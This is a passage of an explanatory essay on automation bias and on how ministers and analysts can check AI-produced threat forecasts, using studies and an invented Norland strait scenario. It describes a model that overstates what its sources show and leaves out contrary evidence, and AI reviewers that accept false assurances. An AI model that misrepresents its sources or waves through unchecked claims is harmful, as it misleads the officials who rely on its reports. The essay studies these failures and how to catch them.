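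The labels made no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw for themselves, perhaps partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. But participants often misjudged what they saw. If the published model has the usual logistic form, participants who watched the sharper clips from one scenario correctly shot a stranger with a rifle about 93 per cent of the time, but also shot a stranger with a camera about 71 per cent of the time. Accurate labels could have prevented many mistakes, but there is no sign that they did.

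With only 81 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect. In those same clips, the estimated effect of accurate labels was zero, but given the margin of error, they could have moved a 50 per cent chance of a correct decision to anywhere between about 40 and 60 per cent. A change of ten percentage points would matter a great deal in combat.

### Officials who receive risk scores

Government offices have used machine forecasts of harm for years, and their records show what officials do outside experiments. In Spain, police who take a report of domestic violence answer 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. A program called VioGén turns the answers into one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level affects whether a woman gets police patrols or little more than follow-up calls.

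Officers can overrule VioGén's score, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, though both may come from the same official source. The figure predates the major overhaul of VioGén reported in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

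A 95 per cent acceptance rate does not show how often officers defer to VioGén, because they might have made many of the same decisions alone. Suppose they would have chosen the same risk level as VioGén in 90 of 100 cases. They then disagreed with it in ten cases and overruled it in five, so they gave way half the time. If they would have chosen the same level in only 60 cases, they gave way in 35 of 40 disagreements, or almost nine times in ten. Spain could find out which case is closer by having officers record their own judgement before they see the score.

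In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Of 98 homicide victims whose scores appeared in judicial reports, VioGén had rated 55 (56 per cent) as being at negligible or low risk.

That is a terrible record for women who needed protection, but an officer who ignored VioGén's scores would still be discarding useful information. In 2024 about 83 per cent of active cases had a rating that indicated little risk. If the share was similar in the years covered by the judicial reports, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones, even though they received more protection. The interior ministry also says that some of the killings happened more than a year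 after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

Other officials may also defer to the score. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a judge near Seville for a restraining order after her husband had punched and choked her. Judges are supposed to be a check on VioGén, but this one refused, citing the system's "negligible" rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. A second official adds little protection if their main evidence is the score the first official accepted.

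Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a faulty tool. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

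A technical fault fed some wrong information into the tool, often by recording zeros where a family had a history, so some workers saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. The workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

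This is some of the best evidence that human oversight can work in an ordinary office, but it is limited because most of the errors were small and the fault did not affect cases at random. The "wrong" scores were also miscalculations, rather than correctly calculated scores that turned out to be wrong about a child. The workers had a good chance of noticing a miscalculation because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

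People who are free to overrule a machine can also introduce errors of their own or correct only some of the machine's. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Another study examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of clerical mistakes. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenders but discounted those that were too harsh.

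### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the type of task, though newer evidence fits it poorly. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as reading cockpit instruments or medical images, where someone could in principle know the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions, where every forecaster will sometimes be wrong and people may abandon a program after seeing it fail. A threat forecast is a prediction, so this pattern would suggest that officials are more likely to reject it than defer to it. But Israeli personnel were averse to a machine that identified targets, and Spanish police nearly always accept predictions about violent men.

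What officials know independently of the machine may matter more. The Australian trainees could see the stranger, and the Allegheny workers had spoken to the caller. Spanish officers interview the victim, but VioGén's score already reflects the answers they enter, so they may feel they have little to add. A minister who reads a forecast about a foreign army usually has no direct knowledge of that army.

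Disagreeing with a machine also takes effort. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In some Spanish provinces a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and targeting officers could face similar pressure. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in pace by comparing a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. People who carefully examine a dozen recommendations in an experiment may behave quite differently when they have to review a thousand.

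Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is especially a problem with rare threats, because even a program that always predicts peace will probably be right for years. Officials could easily mistake that record for skill and stop looking for warning signs themselves.

Deference also depends on the blame people expect. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions. Kahn and colleagues add that people usually judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who rejects a machine's recommendation to strike is choosing inaction, which might account for some of the aversion in the Israeli experiments. But if an official rejects a machine's warning and the attack comes,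 investigators will find the warning in the files, so accepting even a poor forecast may feel safer.

"Aversion" and "bias" mean different things in different studies. The Israeli researchers compared a machine with human advisers, the main West Point analysis compared people's final answers with the truth, and the Spanish figure compares the officer's decision with the score. The same people could therefore show aversion by the Israeli measure, because they trust a machine less than a human adviser, and automation bias by the West Point measure, because they still trust it more than its accuracy deserves.

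### Forecasts and policy advice

In these studies, people judge whether a plane is hostile, whether to fire or whether a family needs help. A decision about sending ships to Taiwan is different because it has many possible answers, takes days or weeks and involves several people. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is closer to that kind of decision. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, and varied the features of the systems he described. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight.

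Lushenko argues that these survey results contradict the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that senior officers have discriminating opinions about AI, but opinions given in a survey are a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. An officer who sincerely prefers systems with human control may still sign a machine's assessment late at night when a general wants it within the hour.

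Researchers can measure deference to a forecast by how far people move towards it. Suppose an analyst gives a blockade a 10 per cent chance, sees a model's forecast of 40 per cent and changes the estimate to 25 per cent. The analyst has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points between the two estimates, so the model's advice has a weight of one half. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the analyst and the model usually are.

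Even that test might underestimate deference in a real office, because analysts commit to an answer before they see the advice. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, recommends this order as a safeguard. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" could reverse it by drafting key judgments first, which would leave analysts with no earlier answer of their own to defend.

Some evidence supports this concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot's suggestions to people who were writing with its help shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own. The Princeton experiment mentioned earlier found that a chatbot could make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A language model can also give reasons and answer objections, which the one-line suggestions in the aircraft experiments could not. This might help a sceptical analyst expose a weak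 argument, or it might persuade the analyst to drop a sound doubt.

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure any effects of long use. In a clinical study cited by Bengio and colleagues, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. Analysts who let a model read the cables for a year might similarly become worse at noticing what it leaves out.

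A more realistic test would give three groups of analysts the same set of cables. Two groups would also get a draft assessment with a planted fault, such as an invented shipment or a missing report of troop movements. One of these groups would believe that a language model wrote the draft, and the other that a colleague did. The third group would write an assessment from the cables alone. The invented shipment would test for errors of commission, and the missing report for errors of omission. Officials would then read the finished assessments and decide what to do, which would show whether a second reader catches what the first one missed.

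## What a decision-maker can check in an AI-produced analysis

Someone who receives an AI-produced threat report can check whether its sources exist and support its claims, whether the conclusion follows from them, whether the system has been right before on similar questions, and whether an independent method gives the same answer. A minister can do little of this alone, because most of it requires either staff with access to secret files or records kept since long before the crisis.

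In an invented case, a defence minister receives two pages from an analyst who used a language model. The analyst writes that Norland, a neighbouring country, has a 70 per cent chance of closing the Kell Strait to foreign ships within 60 days. The evidence is a satellite image of six minelayers taking on fuel, an intercepted order cancelling naval leave, and a newspaper story about rising shipping insurance rates. The analyst adds that Norland cancelled leave before both earlier closures, that the forecasting system is 95 per cent accurate, and that a second AI model reached the same conclusion.

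| Check | Who can do it | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | An analyst cleared to open the originals | Hours | Evidence left out of the report |
| Reasoning | Any careful reader, including the minister | Minutes | False or missing facts |
| Past record | The agency or an outside tester | Months of stored forecasts | A threat unlike the earlier ones |
| Independent method | A separate team with other data | Days of extra work | Errors that both methods share |

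### Sources and reasoning

To check the sources, a second analyst opens each original and compares it with the sentence that relies on it. In the Norland case, a quick search would have confirmed that all three sources exist but missed the problems with how the model used them. The image shows six ships beside a pier with no sign of fuelling, the order cancels leave on one ship, and the newspaper attributes the insurance rates to winter storms.

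Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, describe the same gap as the difference between relevance and sufficiency. For example, a company's policy may require regular reviews of who can use its computers without naming anyone to carry them out. Their software compares policies with 1,007 items in an American security standard, marks each item as fully, partly or not covered, and displays the passages behind each mark. When they compared its marks with those of experts at two organisations, the software scored about 89 and 82 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches and equals 100 per cent for perfect agreement.

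Software of this kind could do much of the tedious work on a threat report, but the task would be harder than with a policy manual. A manual is meant to be complete and clear, while an intercepted message is often a fragment from someone who may be lying.

An office too busy to check every claim does better to start with those that would change the decision if they were wrong, which in this case are the claims about the ships and the cancelled leave. A random sample can miss false claims. If a longer report has 20 sourced claims and two are false, an analyst who checks five at random has only a 45 per cent chance of finding a false one. Checking ten raises the chance to 76 per cent.

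The minister can check the reasoning personally. A source check would confirm the analyst's statement that Norland cancelled leave before both earlier closures, but the minister should also ask how often Norland cancelled leave and then did nothing. If it has cancelled leave 12 times and closed the strait after two of them, the cancellation alone suggests about a 17 per cent chance of closure.

### Whether readers can recognise a good forecast

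A reader who finds no error in a well-argued report may conclude that the forecast is good. Forecasting tournaments can test that inference, because many forecasters write down their reasons and the organisers later learn who was right. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's written reasons on a five-point scale, without seeing the probabilities that went with those reasons.

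Across 5,190 of these explanations, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was even though the raters had already made forecasts on the same questions and used a checklist of good forecasting habits. They strongly preferred long explanations, and a measure of length had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings but almost none with accuracy. They also gave hardly any weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast once the researchers allowed for other features of the text.

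The correlation of 0.07 understates readers' ability, because luck strongly affects the accuracy of any single forecast. Even a forecaster's record from the previous season had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. In a later study of 42,809 explanations, the correlation for readers' ratings was 0.19. A minister would also see the probability, and could notice when the reasons did not fit it.

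People wrote all the explanations that these readers rated. Length should count for even less when a language model wrote the text.

Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying the problem. The combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for readers' judgments, but it did slightly worse than readers in the later study. It was much better at identifying weak explanations than at telling good ones from excellent ones. An intelligence service could use such a score to send poor drafts back, but a high score would be little reason to trust a forecast.

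### The system's record

A forecaster's past accuracy is a better guide to their future accuracy than the quality of their prose. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' results in one season and the next. Their measure also gave higher scores to people who answered more questions, so part of the correlation may reflect steady effort. Past results were still by far the strongest of the signs they compared at the forecaster level.

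The claim that the Norland system is "95 per cent accurate" is a poor substitute for such a record. Suppose the agency tested two systems on 1,000 past weeks, in 100 of which Norland's navy mounted an operation. The first system misses 50 of the operations and raises no false alarms. The second catches all 100 but raises 50 false alarms. Both are right in 950 weeks, or 95 per cent of the time, but all of the first system's alarms are correct and a third of the second's are false.

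A minister should ask for the system's earlier forecasts on similar questions. If it gave 40 naval operations a chance of about 70 per cent each and only 14 happened, its forecasts were too high, and bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If it has made only five such forecasts and two of the operations happened, the record is weak evidence, because a calibrated system would see two or fewer happen about one time in six.

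A record can also go out of date. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from their training data. Suppliers also replace language models every few months. An agency that wants a usable record has to store every forecast with the version of the model that made it. It also has to be careful when testing a new version on old questions, because its training data may include the answers.

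Few governments have an office ready to do this. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Respondents agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test and evaluate AI systems. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, write that what decision-makers believe AI can do "matters as much as a model's abilities". An official who misjudges AI may rely on it too much in one field and dismiss it in another. Shanahan and Reiner add that in the Pentagon's early experience, algorithms failed where the data were dirtiest, testing was thin and stakes were highest. All three conditions are common in threat forecasting.

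A majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable, and respondents disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. A larger sample does not reduce bias if worried people are more willing to answer, although the foreword describes the sample size as a guard against bias. The survey is better evidence that a testing office is missing, which practitioners would know from their own work, than it is of how large the danger is.

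### What British officials asked for

Hughes and colleagues carried out the Alan Turing Institute's study for British intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed earlier work and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government had to respond to a threat to an election, using assessments based on the invented output of a plausible AI system.

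The officials examined the AI material much more critically than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted a system's detection of an event more than its explanation of the cause. In the Norland case, they might have accepted that six ships were at the pier but not that the ships were there to close the strait. They considered the AI's findings a good reason to investigate, but not enough on their own for a high-stakes decision.

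Above all, they wanted corroboration from sources that did not depend on AI and that a person could interpret. Such sources are less likely to repeat an AI's mistakes. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in five. Both will be wrong 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 15 per cent of the time if the second repeats three-quarters of the first's mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text and given the same cables may well share mistakes, and the risk is greater if the second also reads the first's draft.

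For the Norland report, an independent check would mean giving the original intelligence to an analyst who has not seen the draft. That analyst might search more widely and find that Norland has announced a mine-clearing exercise for the same month. The draft omits this, and someone who checked only its sources would not have found it. However, Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up all the time the AI saved.

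Only a minority of the 16 officials asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained the model. Those who understood the technology led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant felt unable to decide at all because they knew too little about AI. The officials considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. A minister who cannot follow the discussion is in effect leaving the decision to the people who can, which weakens oversight.

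The researchers made six recommendations:

- The body that sets standards for British intelligence analysis should issue guidance on describing AI-related uncertainty and on when to tell decision-makers about the use of AI.
- Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
- The government's academy for intelligence assessment should work out what training analysts need.
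- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in AI and in how it is tested.
- Decision-makers should have the option of a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting that relies on AI.
- A formal programme should accredit AI systems for intelligence work against minimum standards.

Most of this would make the four checks easier. Accreditation would give a minister some of the evidence for a system's record, and the technical annexes would help staff question the system. But the stated purpose of the training for decision-makers is to "build their trust", and Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar. Familiarity is a poor reason to check less, because in the nine-country aircraft survey, people with a moderate knowledge of AI were, if anything, the most likely to change their answers on its advice.

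Sixteen officials who knew that researchers were watching them can't represent every minister in a real crisis, according to the study itself. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's. The recommendations were for intelligence bodies, so they did not cover West Midlands Police. Eighteen months later, the force was sending claims from Copilot to a safety committee that had no way to tell that they came from Copilot.

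### Putting uncertainty into words

British analysts express probability with a fixed vocabulary called the Probability Yardstick, in which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. They separately rate their confidence in the evidence and analysis behind the judgement. American intelligence agencies use their own scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

Agencies introduced such scales because people interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 American analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

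A scale of probability terms doesn't help a reader who doesn't know it, and even a reader who does may need a number. Suppose the minister's country could send its tankers round the Kell Strait for £20 million, which would save £30 million if Norland closed the strait. The detour is worthwhile if the chance of a closure is above 67 per cent, but "likely" covers probabilities both above and below that figure. A minister who takes the word to mean "nearly certain" will pay for the detour when the probability is 55 per cent, and one who takes it to mean "a bit more than even" may refuse when it is 75.

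A decision-maker may take "unlikely" to mean that a danger can be ignored. On the British scale, it means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

An analyst's confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. An analyst may put the chance of a closure at 50 per cent because long experience shows that about half of such crises end in one, or because there is almost no information. The minister might act on the first estimate today but spend another day collecting intelligence before acting on the second. If the report gives only the words "about even", the minister cannot tell which basis the estimate has.

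AI makes this harder. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce a model's various error rates to one measure of accuracy and one of consistency, then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would influence the wording of the final report. A busy minister needs something this simple, but the two systems that were each 95 per cent accurate could receive the same rating even though one misses half of all operations and the other misses none. Analysts should at least state in the report whether the system's usual mistake is a false alarm or a miss.

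A language model may also write "likely" in its everyday sense, since most of its training text does not follow any agency's probability scale. An analyst who leaves the word in the final report gives it an official meaning that may differ from the model's usage. The safest practice is to ask the model for a probability, check how often past forecasts with similar probabilities came true, and print the number beside the word.

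### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, yet officials often ask for one when they do not trust a machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews the research and reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking a sudoku solution, for instance, is much quicker than finding it.

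In the Norland report, a link to the exact line of the intercepted order makes an error easy to find. A page about Norland's strategic culture would take an expert days to check, and most readers would be persuaded without checking it. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer, so a minister who refutes them may still not know why the model gave a figure of 70 per cent. An official should therefore ask for explanations that cite something they can check, such as a document, a calculation or a past case.

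Liu and Gao also cite evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Before opening the model's forecast, an analyst in the Norland case would read the main intelligence and write down a probability, the main reason for it and what would change it. If the analyst wrote 20 per cent and the model's forecast is 70 per cent, the analyst would look for the cause of the gap, which might be the ten occasions when Norland cancelled leave and did nothing.

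Without that first answer, the analyst might start from 70, subtract a little for caution and stop at 55. Psychologists call this anchoring. Hughes and colleagues give the example of officials who stay alarmed by an early AI report of an imminent attack even after human analysts have judged the risk lower.

Writing down both forecasts also builds a record. After a year, the agency can compare the analysts' first answers, the model's forecasts and the final versions with what happened. It may find that the analysts' changes improve the model's forecasts, or that the changes make the forecasts worse and analysts should make fewer of them.

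The method requires the analyst to read much of the material that the AI was supposed to read for them, and the analyst may become attached to a careless first answer and reject a better forecast. A minister usually knows too little about a foreign navy to produce a useful first estimate, but can decide in advance how high the risk must be to justify a detour for the tankers. A minister who settles on 67 per cent before opening the report will find it harder to change that threshold to suit an impressive argument.

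### AI as the checker

Human checking is slow, so agencies will want AI to check AI. Liu and Gao tested how well language models question another program's findings. They asked models to decide whether pieces of computer code had security flaws, and gave them notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes were true, but others falsely said that a safety check was present or missing. The models also had the code, so they could have verified every note. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired code, 11 model set-ups from four suppliers and 16,572 audits.

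False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often accepted assurances that all was well, but when told that a check was missing, they tended to look for it and find it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

The same weakness would be dangerous in the review of a threat assessment, even though an assessment is different from code. An AI reviewer might examine the claim that Norland is preparing to lay mines, but accept without question a statement that an analyst has verified the intercept or that there is no unusual activity at the other ports.

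Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably. The most promising instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new examples. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false and did no harm when they were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance. An agency could similarly have one program test each claim in a threat report against the original intelligence, without seeing the conclusion, before another program or a person reviews the whole report.

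Judging an overall argument is harder than checking a claim. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research, which resemble threat assessments in that nobody can quickly find out whether a judgement about them was right. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better, and tested whether models picked the same one.

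The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. That score may overstate its skill, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60 per cent roughly half the time. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real skill. The other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

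Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so an official who asks a model to choose between two assessments of Norland should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, even though they were instructed not to. An AI reviewer might likewise favor a report that gives the minister a direct answer over one explaining that the evidence does not support any.

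The human standard in this test is uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, and even when they agreed, they could have been wrong. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The models also had no web search, so the test is better evidence of the quality of quick judgements than of what a model could do with a day to work and access to sources.

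Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a test in which models designed AI experiments, another AI agent ran them, and the models used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin of error was wide. Nobody can rerun the next 60 days in the Kell Strait to see how often Norland closes it. But a model with access to the archives can count how often Norland has cancelled naval leave, and a person can check the count.

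## When relying on the machine is the better choice

A minister who checks a machine's forecast will sometimes override it, and the override can also be wrong. If a system is right more often than the officials who use it, and they cannot tell which of its outputs are wrong, their overrides will lower accuracy on average.

### What overrides cost

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about border incidents correctly 80 per cent of the time, an official does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 38 times, and the system is right in 24 of those and the official in 14. An official who always sides with the system gets 80 cases right. An official who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 75. To beat 80, the official would have to override the system in these disagreements more than 1.7 times as often when it is wrong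 as when it is right (24 divided by 14).

In experiments, people can tell good AI advice from bad, but not well enough to do better than they would by accepting all of it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements on ten sets of cases, including skin lesions, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When its advice contradicted their first answer, people rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice but also 66 per cent of the right advice. Because contradicting advice was more often right than wrong, people rejected about 14 correct pieces of advice and 10 wrong ones in 100 typical cases. They would have got three or four more cases right by accepting everything.

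The loss from not following the model can be larger. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a 2025 paper on lie detection, people judged whether statements were truthful with help from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right 76 per cent of the time, and would have been right about 89 per cent of the time if they had always followed the model.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The stored record of first answers and final forecasts described earlier would show a ministry which of its own officials also outperform the machine.

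An override is also more likely to help when the official knows a fact that the system lacks. For example, an ambassador may have learned that Norland cancelled leave on a ship because of an outbreak of illness. A general feeling that 70 per cent is too high is a much weaker reason to change the forecast.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

Whether to rely on a machine depends on how good the officials' own judgement is, and the largest public dataset on this is discouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all studying at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

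Statements that the officials rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question. They had some sense of which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Some 96 per cent of them would have scored better by making every judgement less certain.

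The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. An official who hears "Will Norland close the strait?" may be too alarmed before reading any evidence. Language models don't solve this problem, because their answers in the Iran test also shifted with the question.

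These surveys measured quick intuitions, and finished intelligence reports may be much better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were systematically underconfident. Comparing 0.280 with a machine's score on different questions would also be unfair, because some questions are harder than others. But a busy official adjusting a prepared forecast minutes before a meeting relies on intuition, so the surveys are most relevant to this kind of override, which is the kind that needs defending.

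Officials can improve with about two minutes of reading. Those who read about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). Even the better score is worse than the result of answering 50 per cent every time, but a ministry should try such training before it concludes that its staff ought to defer to the machine.

### Combining people and machines

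Officials can combine a machine's advice with their own judgment. Early research on such combinations was disappointing, though most of it used systems far weaker than today's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

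The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73, and the two together with 69. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, officials are worst at judging when to override the machine in the fields where it outperforms them.

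A newer reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is more hopeful. It found that researchers told participants whether their answers were right in only 10 of the 74 papers that reported those experiments. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session without finding out. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though the margin of error included no gain. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

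Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a chatbot helps people forecast. In November 2023 they asked 991 people six questions about the end of the year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Some participants could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. When each version was asked the Mediterranean question directly, the superforecaster version's forecast was 20 per cent too high and the overconfident version's was 471 per cent too high.

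Both assistants reduced people's errors, by 24 and 28 per cent, a difference that was not significant. With one unusual question excluded, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the poor one by 29. The comparison group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the study does not measure the benefit over having no AI. Most participants probably had little idea how many flights or Bitcoin calculations to expect, and even a poor assistant may have kept them from guessing wildly. A poor assistant would be less useful to an analyst who has studied one navy for ten years, and could do more harm to their forecasts.

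The skill of the human partner may matter more than the choice of model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) draws this conclusion from a test of 26 three-person teams on live Polymarket questions. Only 14 teams had AI, divided among four models, so the study provides little evidence about any one model.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a better one. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten crises a 30 per cent chance of turning violent, while a model gives five of them 60 per cent and the other five zero. Two of the first five turn violent, as does one of the others. The analyst's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 and the model's is 0.24. But if the analyst moves each estimate a third of the way towards the model's, to 40 per cent for the first five and 20 per cent for the others, the score improves to 0.20. The blend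 helps because the model, though far too confident, can somewhat distinguish the more dangerous crises from the rest, which the analyst cannot.

The general formula is

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's, and λ is how far to move. The best λ is the average of (f − g)(o − g) divided by the average of (f − g)², where o is the outcome, as in the Brier score. It is positive when the model tends to disagree in the right direction, and in the example it is one third.

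Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this idea on 4,974 resolved questions that already had forecasts from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models, none of which could search the web, had a Brier score about 25 per cent worse than the existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts alone by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.80 to 4.90). The gain was similar on 1,173 later questions, but too uncertain to confirm the result.

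The models received an average weight of about 20 per cent in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, but 3 per cent in those with the most. Secret questions about foreign armies have no market and only a few analysts, so a model may add more there, though Tiwari and colleagues did not test such questions. They also found that showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved what it added. An agency should therefore have its analysts and the model make their forecasts without access to each other's numbers.

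### The hybrid confirmation tree

Calculating good weights requires a long record. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a method that needs none:

1. An analyst and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second analyst, who also works independently, decides.

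If each analyst is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The tree is right in three cases: the first analyst and the machine are both right, the two analysts outvote a wrong machine, or the second analyst and the machine outvote a wrong first analyst. If each analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, the tree is right 82.6 per cent of the time and uses an average of 1.38 analysts per question. A majority vote of three such analysts would be right 78.4 per cent of the time and use an average of 2.42.

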